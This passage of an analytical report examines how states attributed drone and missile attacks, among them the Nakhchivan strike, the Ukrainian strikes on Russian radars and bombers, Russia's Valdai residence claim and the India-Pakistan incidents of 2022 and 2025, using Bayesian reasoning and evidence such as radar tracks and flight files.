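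Ismayilbeyli's explanation would reconcile Pezeshkian's apology with his denial, because Pezeshkian might not have known what a local unit had done. It would also be a convenient excuse if Tehran had ordered the strike. If Azerbaijan's monitoring was accurate, the drones were very unlikely to have been launched from outside Iran, but the monitoring could hardly have shown who gave the order. Israeli agents could in principle have launched them from Iranian soil, although Iran offered no evidence of this. Doing so would have been a big risk for Israel, because Azerbaijan is a close partner that supplies much of its oil.

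Neither country is known to have published the results of its investigation. On 15 July Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, still described the event as an "alleged" Iranian strike. Later that month Yahya Rahim Safavi, a Revolutionary Guards general who had advised Khamenei, called the strikes on Azerbaijan a "clear provocation" and said an internal inquiry had begun, according to Vesti.az's Russian-language report *Сафави*. He appears to have meant the March attack. Iran had promised an inquiry into it more than four months earlier.

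### Iran's accusation that the attacks were staged

On 15 March Iran's central military command, Khatam al-Anbiya, accused the United States and Israel of attacking Iran's neighbours with LUCAS drones to frame Iran. Its spokesman cited recent attacks in Turkey, Kuwait and Iraq, according to ARY News' *Iran alleges US, Israel of using ‘Shahed drone clones’ for false-flag operation* (2026). Araghchi made a similar accusation about attacks on Arab states and offered to set up a joint inquiry with countries in the region, according to Shafaq News' *Araghchi accuses US of using Iran‑style drones to attack Arab states* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *CENTCOM*, reported that Araghchi gave no evidence and that CENTCOM rejected the claim, saying its drones struck only Iranian military capabilities.

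Iran's argument rested on three points. The first was that the American copy existed, which was true but showed only that such an operation was possible. Iran also said that it officially claimed all its strikes, so an unclaimed attack must be someone else's. This is hard to reconcile with Pezeshkian's statement that his forces had been firing out of control. Finally, Iranian officials pointed out that foreign governments had confirmed some strikes did not come from Iran.

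That was true of at least one attack. Overnight from 1 to 2 March, a drone hit a hangar at RAF Akrotiri, a British air base in Cyprus. Middle East Eye's *UK says drone attack on Cyprus base was not launched from Iran* (2026) reports that Britain's defence ministry identified a Shahed-type drone but ruled out a launch from Iran. The ministry suspected a pro-Iranian militia in Lebanon or western Iraq, and an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the drone had come from Lebanon, according to NV's *Iranian drone that struck RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus launched from Lebanon*. The case is a good reason not to assume that every Shahed was launched from Iran, but it doesn't support the idea that the United States or Israel launched one.

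The best physical evidence from the Gulf predates the accusation. On 3 March the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) displayed wreckage that it identified as Iranian Shahed-136, Shahed-107 and Shahed-238 drones. A copy of the Shahed-136 could not explain the wreckage of the other two models. CSIS also describes an open-source analysis of debris and video from the UAE that found signs of a Russian-made Geran-2. The drone's serial markings pointed to a factory in Izhevsk, and it had a Russian navigation system designed to resist jamming. If Iran fired it, as seems likely, the markings pointed to a state that had not launched it.

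This wreckage and Pezeshkian's apology refute the idea that the United States or Israel staged the whole drone campaign. But the Iranian command's narrower claim, that some attacks were staged, is unproven. The wreckage displayed on 3 March can't show who carried out an attack a week later. Libnanews' *What if the attacks on the Gulf were part of an Israeli*, which took the possibility seriously, acknowledged that there was no public technical evidence of Israeli drone launches against the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

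The claim is also implausible as Iran stated it. A LUCAS would be a poor choice for framing Iran because its small engine could give it away. A careful forger would use a captured Shahed, and Cooper's account implies that the Americans had at least one. Iran could have made a much better case by showing a LUCAS engine from one of the disputed sites, with proof of where it was found, since wreckage can be moved. A video of a LUCAS lying in the Iraqi desert was already online by 2 March, according to Militarnyi's *LUCAS*.

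Iranian media also misidentified wreckage. A photograph from Iran's Tasnim agency showed a downed attack drone, captioned as Israeli. In ARES's *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* (2026), weapons analysts judged with moderate-to-high confidence that a state-owned company in the UAE had made the drone, though this doesn't prove that the UAE launched it.

### What a matching airframe is worth

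The updating rule from the beginning shows how much a copy weakens the evidence. Suppose a drone hits a port in a neutral country, and its analysts start at even odds that Iran's armed forces launched it. The numbers here are invented. The last two rows each start from the 67 per cent in the second row and add one more clue.

| Clue | Chance if Iran launched it | Chance if someone else did | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Iran did it |
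|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed airframe, before any copy exists | 0.90 | 0.03 | 30 | 97% |
| Shahed airframe, once copies exist | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 67% |
| Copies exist, and the engine is Iranian | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 89% |
| Copies exist, and a radar track begins over Iran | 0.70 | 0.02 | 35 | 99% |

An Iranian engine almost rules out a LUCAS, but a militia that Iran supplies would use the same engine, so the analysts can't be sure that Iran launched the drone. A track that begins over Iran is much better evidence because neither an American ship nor a militia in Lebanon could easily produce one.

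The probability that a drone came from Iran also depends on the starting odds. CSIS counted 1,422 drones detected by the UAE between 1 and 8 March. If 99 in every 100 drones heading for the UAE came from Iran, the odds for any one of them start at 99 to 1, and even the weak match in the second row raises the probability to 99.5 per cent. The copy causes much more doubt about an isolated strike on a country that Iran was not otherwise attacking, such as Azerbaijan.

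### Why tracks matter more than debris, and where they fail

A forger can plant an Iranian engine at a crash site but can fake a radar track only by flying a drone along the route or tampering with the radar data. The difficulty is that a track begins where the radar first sees the drone, which may be far from the launch site. Because the earth curves, a ground radar can't see a low-flying drone beyond a distance of roughly

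d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the drone in metres. A radar on a 25-metre mast can see a drone flying at 100 metres from at most 62 kilometres away. At the Shahed's speed, that is the last 21 minutes of a flight that may have taken hours. Since the drone can follow a programmed route with turns, the direction it arrives from is only a weak clue to where it started. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle see the same drone from about 430 kilometres. Nakhchivan was an easier case, because a radar there could plausibly see some way into Iran.

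Detecting the launch would be better still. A small rocket launches the Shahed and burns out quickly, so its flash is much harder for a satellite to spot than a ballistic missile's. According to CSIS, crews can also launch Shaheds from ships and railway wagons, which makes it harder to know where to look.

Another weakness of radar data is that outsiders must trust the radar's owner. Tracks from two countries that don't coordinate their accounts would be more convincing. Publishing a track also reveals what the radar can detect. Operators also make mistakes in a crowded sky. Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters that they mistook for enemy aircraft. By May 2026 the UAE had months of practice at tracking drones, but when a strike caused a fire near its Barakah nuclear power plant that month, L'Orient Today (2026) reported that the origin of the attack was still unclear.

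### How a denial can help avoid a war

Aliyev publicly threatened retaliation after the Nakhchivan strike, which made it hard for him to do nothing. Pezeshkian's denial and promise to investigate gave Aliyev a reason to wait without withdrawing the accusation. In their call three days after the strike, Aliyev asked for a thorough investigation, and the two presidents discussed joint economic projects. Azerbaijan also resumed cargo traffic with Iran, according to Newdosh's *Pezeshkian promised Aliyev to investigate the drone attack*.

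Iran had good reason not to admit to an attack on Azerbaijan, because doing so would have made it harder for Turkey to stay out. Turkey, a NATO member, has promised to consult and act jointly with Azerbaijan if a third state threatens either country's security.

War may have been avoided for reasons other than the denial. Nobody had died, Azerbaijan wanted to remain neutral, and analysts in Baku quoted by Caucasian Knot expected a diplomatic response even though they thought the strike was probably deliberate. But a denial can be useful even when the victim doesn't believe it, as long as both governments prefer to leave the question open. It would be much less useful after a massacre, or to a leader who wanted a pretext for war.

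Leaving the question open is also risky, because an attacker who escapes blame may try again. Azerbaijan and Iran could still discuss future attacks without agreeing on who had carried out the last one. By Safavi's account, Azerbaijan assured Iran that it hosted no American or Israeli bases. Iran said that Azerbaijan was not a target, but that it would strike back if anyone attacked Iran from Azerbaijani territory.

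## Drone attacks near Russia's leadership and nuclear forces, 2024 to 2025

Unlike the strike on Nakhchivan, the drone attacks on Russia's early-warning radars in 2024 and its strategic bombers in 2025 left little doubt about who was responsible. Ukraine had sent the drones. Moscow knew whose drones they were but not necessarily what they were for, much like Warsaw after Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. It also had to judge whether the United States had helped. In December 2025, Russia reported an attack on one of President Vladimir Putin's homes, but American intelligence concluded that the drones had been heading somewhere else.

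### Drones and sponsors in Russia's nuclear doctrine

Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry's English text, lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is "reliable data on the massive launch" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons and on their crossing of the Russian border. Under a separate clause, Russia treats aggression against it by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by both.

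Both clauses allow Russia to use nuclear weapons but don't require it to. The president decides, and one of the doctrine's stated principles is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response. But Russia can't apply either clause without attributing an act to someone.

For the border clause to apply, radar operators have to establish what the objects are and that they have entered Russia. A hundred cheap decoys may look much like a hundred armed drones. The doctrine doesn't specify how many drones make a launch "massive", or whether they have to be armed. It doesn't name an enemy either, though Russia could hardly retaliate without choosing one.

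Under the joint-attack clause, it may be obvious who launched an attack but unclear who supported it. "Support" could mean ordering the attack, supplying satellite data for it, or having sold the attacker weapons years earlier. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that Putin had proposed the clause that September to dissuade the West from helping Ukraine militarily. Vague wording suits this purpose because Western governments can't tell how much help would trigger the clause.

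The revision also lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. In PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, Polish analysts saw the revision as an attempt to intimidate NATO and did not think it made nuclear use in the Ukraine war more likely.

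Another condition covers attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The 2020 doctrine had a similar condition, and Ukrainian attacks came close to meeting it six months before the revision.

### The early-warning radars, May 2024

On 22 May 2024, or 23 May by some accounts, Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning station at Armavir in southern Russia. Its two Voronezh-DM radars can detect ballistic missiles from about 6,000 kilometres away. Satellite images in RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024) showed significant damage to the buildings that house the radars. Within days, Ukraine attacked a second station, at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Liang's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (2024) reports signs of fire around the Orsk station but no visible damage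 to the radar.

Ukrainian officials said the radars tracked Ukrainian forces and weapons. The horizon formula given earlier is a rough test of this. A radar antenna 30 metres up can detect a drone flying at 100 metres from at most 64 kilometres away, but a ballistic missile at a height of 50 kilometres from about 940. Armavir could therefore have helped Russia spot some of the American ballistic missiles that Ukraine had begun firing at Crimea that April, but hardly any drones. The nuclear policy expert James Acton reached a similar conclusion from more detailed calculations. He also found it implausible that Orsk, which faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China, played any meaningful role in the war, so Ukraine's explanation, though reasonable for Armavir, is weak for Orsk.

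Moscow could have read the strikes in a more alarming way, as preparation for a nuclear attack, because an enemy planning one would want to blind the radars first. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so that enemy would have been the United States. The strikes therefore risked catalytic escalation between Russia and the United States. Pohorilov (2024), in *US concerned about drone strike on Russia's over-the-horizon radar*, relays a Washington Post report that American officials feared such strikes could "dangerously unsettle" Moscow, and Washington formally raised its concerns with Kyiv.

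There is no public evidence that Washington knew of the strikes beforehand. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated on 25 May that the Americans might have known about the operation or even directed it. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov accused the United States only of irresponsibly failing to prevent the attacks. He threatened an "asymmetrical response", but Russia did not attack the United States or its radars.

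Russian commanders had good reason not to expect a nuclear strike. The drones had damaged one station in a large network, and an attacker who wanted to blind Russia would have had to hit many more at almost the same moment.

### Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

A year later, Ukraine attacked the nuclear forces themselves. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones at four strategic bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine reports that the drones took off from containers near the bases. The SBU had smuggled the drones into Russia during an operation that took more than 18 months to prepare. It then published footage of the attack, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible.

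The damage was harder to establish. The SBU claimed to have hit more than 40 aircraft, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said half of them were beyond repair. Two American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. RFE/RL used videos and satellite images to verify that at least 11 strategic bombers had been destroyed, which is much closer to the American estimate than to the Ukrainian one.

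The Kyiv Independent (2025) reports that when reporters asked on 3 June whether President Donald Trump had been informed by Ukraine in advance, White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt replied, "He was not." Trump told Putin by phone the next day that the United States had not known. Whether the United States knew is a narrower question than the one in the Russian doctrine, because a president can truthfully say that nobody told him about an operation even if his country's weapons, money or intelligence helped make it possible.

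Moscow did not argue that the joint-attack clause applied. It called the operation a terrorist attack by Kyiv, and Putin's aide Yury Ushakov told reporters that Trump had said he didn't know about the plans in advance, according to TASS's *Trump tells Putin he was unaware of Kiev plans* (2025). The Kremlin's willingness to repeat that denial through its state news agency suggests it did not want to invoke the clause.

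Putin told Trump that he would have to respond. On 6 June Russia fired missiles and drones at Kyiv and other cities, and its defence ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than three years, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack was retaliation.

Spiderweb also showed that the doctrine's border clause fits drones poorly. Ukraine used more than a hundred drones and destroyed aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, but the drones took off inside Russia and so never crossed its border. The clause on disrupting Russia's nuclear response fit better, but even after losing 10 or 20 bombers, Russia could respond to a nuclear attack with its land-based and submarine-launched missiles.

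### The claim of an attack on Valdai, December 2025

On the afternoon of 29 December 2025, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that 91 Ukrainian drones had attacked Putin's residence near Valdai, in north-western Russia, the night before. He said air defences had shot them all down and there was no damage. At about the same time, Putin told Trump about the alleged attack by phone. Trump had met Zelensky in Florida a day earlier, and both had reported progress towards a peace deal.

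Zelensky called the accusation a lie. Trump said he was "very angry" about the attack. He acknowledged that it might not have happened, but added that "President Putin told me this morning it did", according to *CIA assesses Ukraine was not targeting a Putin residence in drone attack* (2026), a CNN report carried by CP24.

The Russian defence ministry's earlier statements did not mention the residence. Meduza's *Cui bono?* lists the interceptions the ministry reported that day, which show where the figure of 91 came from.

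| Where Russia reported shooting down drones | First report | Later addition | Drones in the Valdai claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryansk region | 49 | – | 49 |
| Novgorod region, which includes Valdai | 18 | 23 | 41 |
| Smolensk region | 1 | – | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 21 | – | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 23 | 91 |

The claim covers every drone the ministry reported over Bryansk, Smolensk and Novgorod. If it is true, none of the 49 drones over Bryansk, a border region that Ukraine often attacks, was heading for a target there. The ministry would have needed to know each drone's destination to make that claim.

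On 30 December reporters asked Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, for evidence. "I don't think there should be any evidence here," he replied. The next day the defence ministry published a map of the drones' supposed routes. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Reveals More Details* (2025) placed the centre of the 50 southern interceptions about 520 kilometres from Valdai. Major General Alexander Romanenkov, who presented the map, didn't explain how the military knew where those drones were going. ISW, a Washington institute that tracks the war, pointed out that Bryansk and Smolensk have military targets of their own.

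Romanenkov said the drones had taken off from northern Ukraine at about 7:20 p.m., according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, but the ministry put the last interceptions at 8:30 the next morning, about 13 hours later. A direct flight of some 700 kilometres would take about five hours at 150 kilometres an hour. Ukraine may have kept launching drones through the night, or some may have taken long detours.

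Fourteen residents of a town near the residence told the news outlet Mozhem Obyasnit that they had received no alerts and heard no explosions, according to Kyiv Post's *Moscow Vows to Provide Evidence After US Rejects Claim* (2026). Their accounts are good evidence against a large air battle near Valdai. But the Novgorod region is bigger than Denmark, so there could have been a raid elsewhere in the region.

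On 31 December the Wall Street Journal reported a CIA assessment that Ukraine had tried to hit a military facility in the same region as Putin's Valdai residence but far from it (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin’s Valdai Residence*). CIA director John Ratcliffe briefed Trump the same day. Other accounts put the facility closer to the residence, and the CIA has not published its evidence.

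Russian officers might have seen drones flying north and assumed that Putin was the target. Meduza cautioned on 30 December that there was not enough information to conclude that Russia had made up the attack. But an honest mistake doesn't easily explain why the Kremlin at first refused to show any evidence, or why Putin said nothing about an attack on his house when he met his military leaders on the morning of 29 December to discuss the front.

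### What a mission file can prove

After the CIA's conclusion became public, Russia produced its best evidence. On 1 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that specialists had extracted a "flight mission file" from the navigation unit of a downed drone, and that the route ended at the president's residence. Admiral Igor Kostyukov, the head of Russian military intelligence, gave the decoded route and a drone controller to an American military attaché. European Pravda's *Russia claims it handed US "evidence" of attempted Ukrainian strike* (2026) quotes him as saying this would "remove any questions".

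A mission file contains the route that an operator loads into a drone before launch, usually as a list of coordinates and heights. The drone may also keep a flight log of where it went. These logs generally include the launch point, the flight track and the serial numbers of the aircraft and some of its parts, according to Kovar and Bollö's *Drone Forensics* (2021). Investigators can get useful data even from unusual designs. In *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023), Kumar and Kothari worked out the flight path and origin of a custom-built drone in a simulated case.

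An authentic mission file identifies a drone's target better than a radar track does, because the file contains the destination, while the track of a drone that air defences shot down shows only the direction it was flying. But the file is evidence about that drone alone. Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones and gave the Americans one controller.

The bigger problem is that Russia had the drone for several days before it handed anything over. Someone who can read a navigation unit's memory may also be able to write to it, and changing the last pair of coordinates would be enough to change the target. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that attackers can alter mission plans and that anyone can tamper with unsecured logs. It recommends two safeguards that would help here only under certain conditions:

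- **Hash chains.** A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each record includes the fingerprint of the one before, so changing one record breaks every later link. But someone who holds the whole chain can simply recalculate the later links. The forgery shows only if somebody else kept a fingerprint from before the change.
- **Digital signatures.** Ukraine's planners could sign each mission file with a secret key that never leaves Ukraine. The drone would carry only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so Russia couldn't forge a signed file after capturing the drone. Russia's announcement did not mention a signature. Outsiders would also need to be sure that the public key was really Ukraine's.

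Honest investigators can also have trouble with flight data. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021) notes that false satellite-navigation signals can corrupt the positions in a flight log, that two logs from the same flight may contradict each other, and that investigators sometimes have to break into the device to extract the data, which alters the evidence.

The file is therefore weak evidence while only Russia vouches for it. Suppose Russia would produce such a file 90 per cent of the time if Ukraine had attacked the residence, and 60 per cent of the time if it had not, since Russia would still have a public accusation to defend and a captured drone to work with. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 50 per cent probability of an attack to only 60 per cent.

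American investigators could compare the route in the controller's memory with any tracks from their own sensors, a check that outsiders could not make from the announcement. A mismatch would be strong evidence of forgery, but a match would prove much less. Russian radars had presumably followed the drone too, so a forger could have kept the real route up to the interception and changed only the part that the drone never flew. The Americans would need Ukrainian evidence, such as planning records or intercepted orders, to confirm the target.

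On 4 January Trump said, "We don't believe that happened, now that we've been able to check." Superville and Madhani (2026), in *‘Something happened nearby’*, don't report whether the check included the controller, but the CIA had reached its conclusion before Russia handed the controller over.

### Why the attacks did not lead to a wider war

Russia retaliated against Ukraine for Valdai anyway. Overnight on 9 January it fired an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile, at the Lviv region as part of a larger bombardment that killed four people in Kyiv. Mediazona's *Oreshnik, act 2* (2026) reports that the defence ministry called the strike a response to the attack on the residence. Three days later the ministry identified the target as an aircraft repair plant. In *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), the conflict monitor ACLED thought the missile was probably a signal to Ukraine's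 allies, who were then negotiating security guarantees that included sending troops.

Putin has not withdrawn the accusation. In June 2026 he said that Kyiv had known he was away when it attacked, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*. *'Putin's paranoia'* (Hodunova, 2026) describes a new ring of air-defence towers around Valdai, which a satellite-image analyst and RFE/RL reported in October. The towers are weak evidence that the December attack happened, since Russia would have reason to protect the residence from Ukrainian drones either way.

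One explanation for the lack of a wider war is that nuclear states discount ambiguous events. They know that sensors fail and allies act on their own, so they wait for much better evidence before risking a nuclear war. Russia's response to the radar strikes fits this explanation. An attack on early-warning radars is among the most alarming things that can happen to a nuclear state, but Russia responded with an accusation and a threat.

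But Russia also held back when there was much less doubt about American involvement. On 21 November 2024, two days after Putin approved the new doctrine, Russia fired its first Oreshnik missile at a defence plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin presented this as a response to Ukraine's use of long-range American and British weapons. Russia knew who had supplied those weapons, but it still attacked Ukraine rather than the suppliers. Fear of war with the United States is enough to explain that choice, and it would explain the response to the radar strikes and Spiderweb equally well.

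Another explanation is that the cases were less ambiguous than they look, because American intelligence could check them. This fits Washington's response to Valdai well. Trump went from anger to doubt in two days, much faster than any government officially attributed the cyberattacks described earlier. Asked later why he had believed Putin, Trump said that "nobody knew at that moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump reverses course, now says Ukraine strike on Putin’s residence didn’t happen* (2026). The intelligence assessment may well have kept him from putting more pressure on Zelensky.

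The American assessment did not stop Russia from firing the Oreshnik missile five days after Trump publicly rejected Russia's account of the attack. If Russia invented the attack, it knew what had happened, so the case provides no evidence of how a nuclear state behaves under uncertainty. If Russia believed its own account, the American assessment failed to persuade it, however the law on mistaken self-defence would treat that belief.

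American intelligence was even less useful for settling whether Washington had sponsored the radar strikes or Spiderweb, because the United States was itself a suspect. Moscow had to rely on its own spies or take Trump's word.

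## India and Pakistan: a missile fired by mistake in 2022 and the drone exchanges of May 2025

On 9 March 2022, Pakistan had only minutes to work out why an Indian missile was flying towards one of its towns, whereas Russia had days or weeks to work out what Ukraine's drones were for. India had fired the missile by mistake, and Pakistan did not fire back. In May 2025, India fired missiles of the same type at Pakistan on purpose, during a four-day conflict in which the two countries also fought their first drone war.

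### The missile that landed at Mian Channu

The missile was an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Its range is 300 to 500 kilometres (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, 2022). Pakistan's air force detected the missile over India at 6:43 p.m., according to a military statement reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). According to the military's account, relayed in *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation* by the Pakistani think tank CASS, it flew 70 to 80 kilometres over India, turned sharply north-west and travelled 124 kilometres into Pakistan at 40,000 feet and up to three times the speed of sound. At top speed, it would have covered the distance inside Pakistan in less than two and a half minutes. It came down at Mian Channu, in Punjab, damaging property but killing nobody.

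The missile's turn towards Pakistan must have looked deliberate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reports that somebody had apparently loaded target coordinates and waypoints into it, possibly for an audit rather than a launch. To fire it, somebody would also have had to bypass its safety locks and enter launch codes. The missile seems to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so India couldn't have stopped it after launch.

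Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2022). India had fired a single missile when there was no crisis, and it was not heading for an obvious military target, all of which would have been odd for an attack.

The same clues would have been less reassuring in wartime. Suppose a lone missile on such a course is ten times as likely in an accident as in an attack. If Pakistan's officers start at even odds, the clues lower the probability of an attack to 9 per cent. By 10 May 2025, after three days of Indian strikes, the officers might have started at 50 to 1 in favour of an attack, and the same clues would have lowered the probability only to 83 per cent. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which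 draws on 30 interviews, experts from both countries raised this danger, and some thought a technical accident could easily have sent the 2025 conflict out of control.

India could have helped by explaining the launch quickly. The two armies have a hotline between their directors-general of military operations, but India did not use it to report the launch. India admitted the accident on 11 March, two days after the launch and a day after Pakistan's military made the incident public.

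No agreement clearly required India to disclose the launch sooner. Under a 2005 agreement, the two countries notify each other at least three days before testing a ballistic missile, which coasts to its target in an arc after its engine burns out. The agreement does not cover the BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies under power, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident anyway. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents, but only those involving nuclear weapons.

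India also changed its explanation. It first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and later human error, including possible lapses by a group captain, according to CASS. Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry (on 12 March, according to Wikipedia's *2022 India–Pakistan missile incident*), but India investigated alone. Pakistan still did not publicly threaten to retaliate, according to Gluck's *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (2022). A later section covers whether India was legally responsible for the accident.

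### Pahalgam: an accusation based mostly on Pakistan's record

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility and then retracted the claim. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied it, called the attack an Indian false flag and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty that their scepticism dated from the 2008 Mumbai attack, after which, in India's view, Pakistan did little with the good evidence it received.

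India released little evidence this time. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary called the published information linking Pakistan to the Resistance Front "scarce". Most outside governments accepted India's conclusion anyway because Pakistan had supported militant groups for so long. Joshua White, a former US official, argues in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) that India has spent a decade persuading its partners to presume Pakistan's guilt, and he calls the false-flag claim implausible.

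In terms of the updating rule, these governments relied almost entirely on their prior odds. Pakistan's record justifies strong suspicion, but it is better evidence that a group based in Pakistan was involved than that the government directed this attack. As White acknowledges, the general pattern of cooperation is obvious, but the details of any one operation are hard to trace. On 12 May Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would no longer distinguish between the masterminds of terrorism and the governments that sponsor them.

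This policy makes it less useful for Pakistan to act through proxies and deny it. It also creates a risk of catalytic escalation, because a militant group that wants a war has a better chance of starting one if India will not wait to find out who gave the order. White also worries that the Indian public now expects retaliation as the first response to an attack, which would leave India's leaders less time to investigate.

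### What each side said about the drones

India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir shortly after midnight on 7 May. It called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory" and said it had hit only terrorist infrastructure. India says it also used the hotline to tell Pakistan that it would stop if Pakistan did not respond. Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths and said it had shot down six Indian jets. Clary found evidence that Pakistan had shot down up to four.

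The drone exchanges began that night. The table summarises the official claims that Clary collected.

| May 2025 | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 7 to 8 | Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles | Denied attacking |
| Morning of 8 | India hit air-defence sites in reply and disabled a radar in Lahore | Shot down 25 Israeli-made drones; four soldiers injured and some equipment damaged |
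| Night of 8 to 9 | Pakistan attacked again, bringing the total to several hundred attacks; India sent drones against four air-defence sites and destroyed a radar | Denied attacking; shot down 48 drones by midday |
| Night of 9 to 10 | India struck 11 military sites; Pakistani drones did limited damage at four bases | Attacked 15 air bases and caused major damage |

Nobody has independently confirmed the totals. Clary found plenty of video of Indian air defences firing on the first two nights, but no images of Pakistani drone debris from the mornings that followed. Gunfire alone is weak evidence of an attack, as the shooting at Borris in Denmark showed, but a false alarm is unlikely when gunners fire in many places on two successive nights, as India's did. Clary concludes that Pakistan did attack and that the drones did almost no damage. Satellite images contradict Pakistan's claim of major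 damage on the last night.

Investigators could tell each side's wreckage apart more easily than in the Gulf war because the two countries had different suppliers. India used Israeli drones such as the Harop, while Pakistan relied on Turkish and Chinese models, as the military scholar Jahara Matisek pointed out in the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025).

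The drones seem to have had several purposes. Indian officials thought Pakistan's early waves were meant to test India's air defences and gather intelligence. According to Indian press reports, most were cheap, basic drones that cluttered radar screens and drew fire. On the last night Pakistan added larger one-way attack drones, which were probably meant to do damage. India targeted radars from the start, and each one it destroyed made later attacks safer for Indian aircraft.

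India also presented its drones as a sign of restraint, saying that it had responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan". This made sense only to people who believed that Pakistan had attacked first. Pakistan denied this, so its public saw the Indian drones of 8 May as fresh aggression, and its military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Later commentators still disagree about who began the exchange. Modern Diplomacy's *Drone Swarms and the Risk of Escalation in South Asia* (2025) says India did, with 30 drones on the night of 7 May, while Clary thinks Pakistan probably did.

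The denial made restraint harder for Pakistan's leaders, though it can't have misled them about whether India was retaliating, since they presumably knew what they had launched. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately on 8 May that their government should have hit back the night before. Even Pakistanis who believed India's version might have thought its reply excessive, because India had answered attacks on smaller towns by sending drones to Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two biggest cities.

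### A nuclear meeting announced and then denied

Early on 10 May, Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The base shares a military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which does Pakistan's nuclear planning, though Clary notes that the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base. A former Indian officer told McClafferty that hitting a target so close to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistan could have read the strike as a threat to destroy its nuclear command. McClafferty considers this the conflict's most serious risk of inadvertent escalation.

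At 7:30 a.m. Pakistani time, Reuters cited the military as saying that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. By 10:30, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif was saying no meeting had been scheduled. In between, the US State Department announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir.

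Clary thinks that the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call, and that Pakistan may have dropped the meeting to allow time for a ceasefire. Both could be true. If the announcement was a signal, it committed Pakistan to very little, because Pakistan could easily call a meeting and cancel it within hours. It may still have influenced the US government, which was already worried the day before because of intelligence it has not disclosed. According to one report that McClafferty cites, the intelligence suggested that India had launched a BrahMos missile at Pakistan.

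The hotline helped end the fighting, but only after a delay. Pakistan's director-general of military operations called at 9:15 a.m. Indian time. India said his counterpart was busy in meetings, though Clary suspects the government was deciding what he should say. The two officers spoke briefly at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30. During the four-hour wait to talk, neither side could be sure that the other had finished attacking. India had not used the hotline in 2022 either, when it urgently needed to explain the missile it had fired by mistake.

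### The spokesman who admitted losing two jets

On 8 May a fake video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighters. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference in December 2024 and found that the voice was probably AI-generated. The Times of India, The Statesman, the Free Press Journal and the channel News18 Bangla reported the admission as real, then removed or rewrote their stories.

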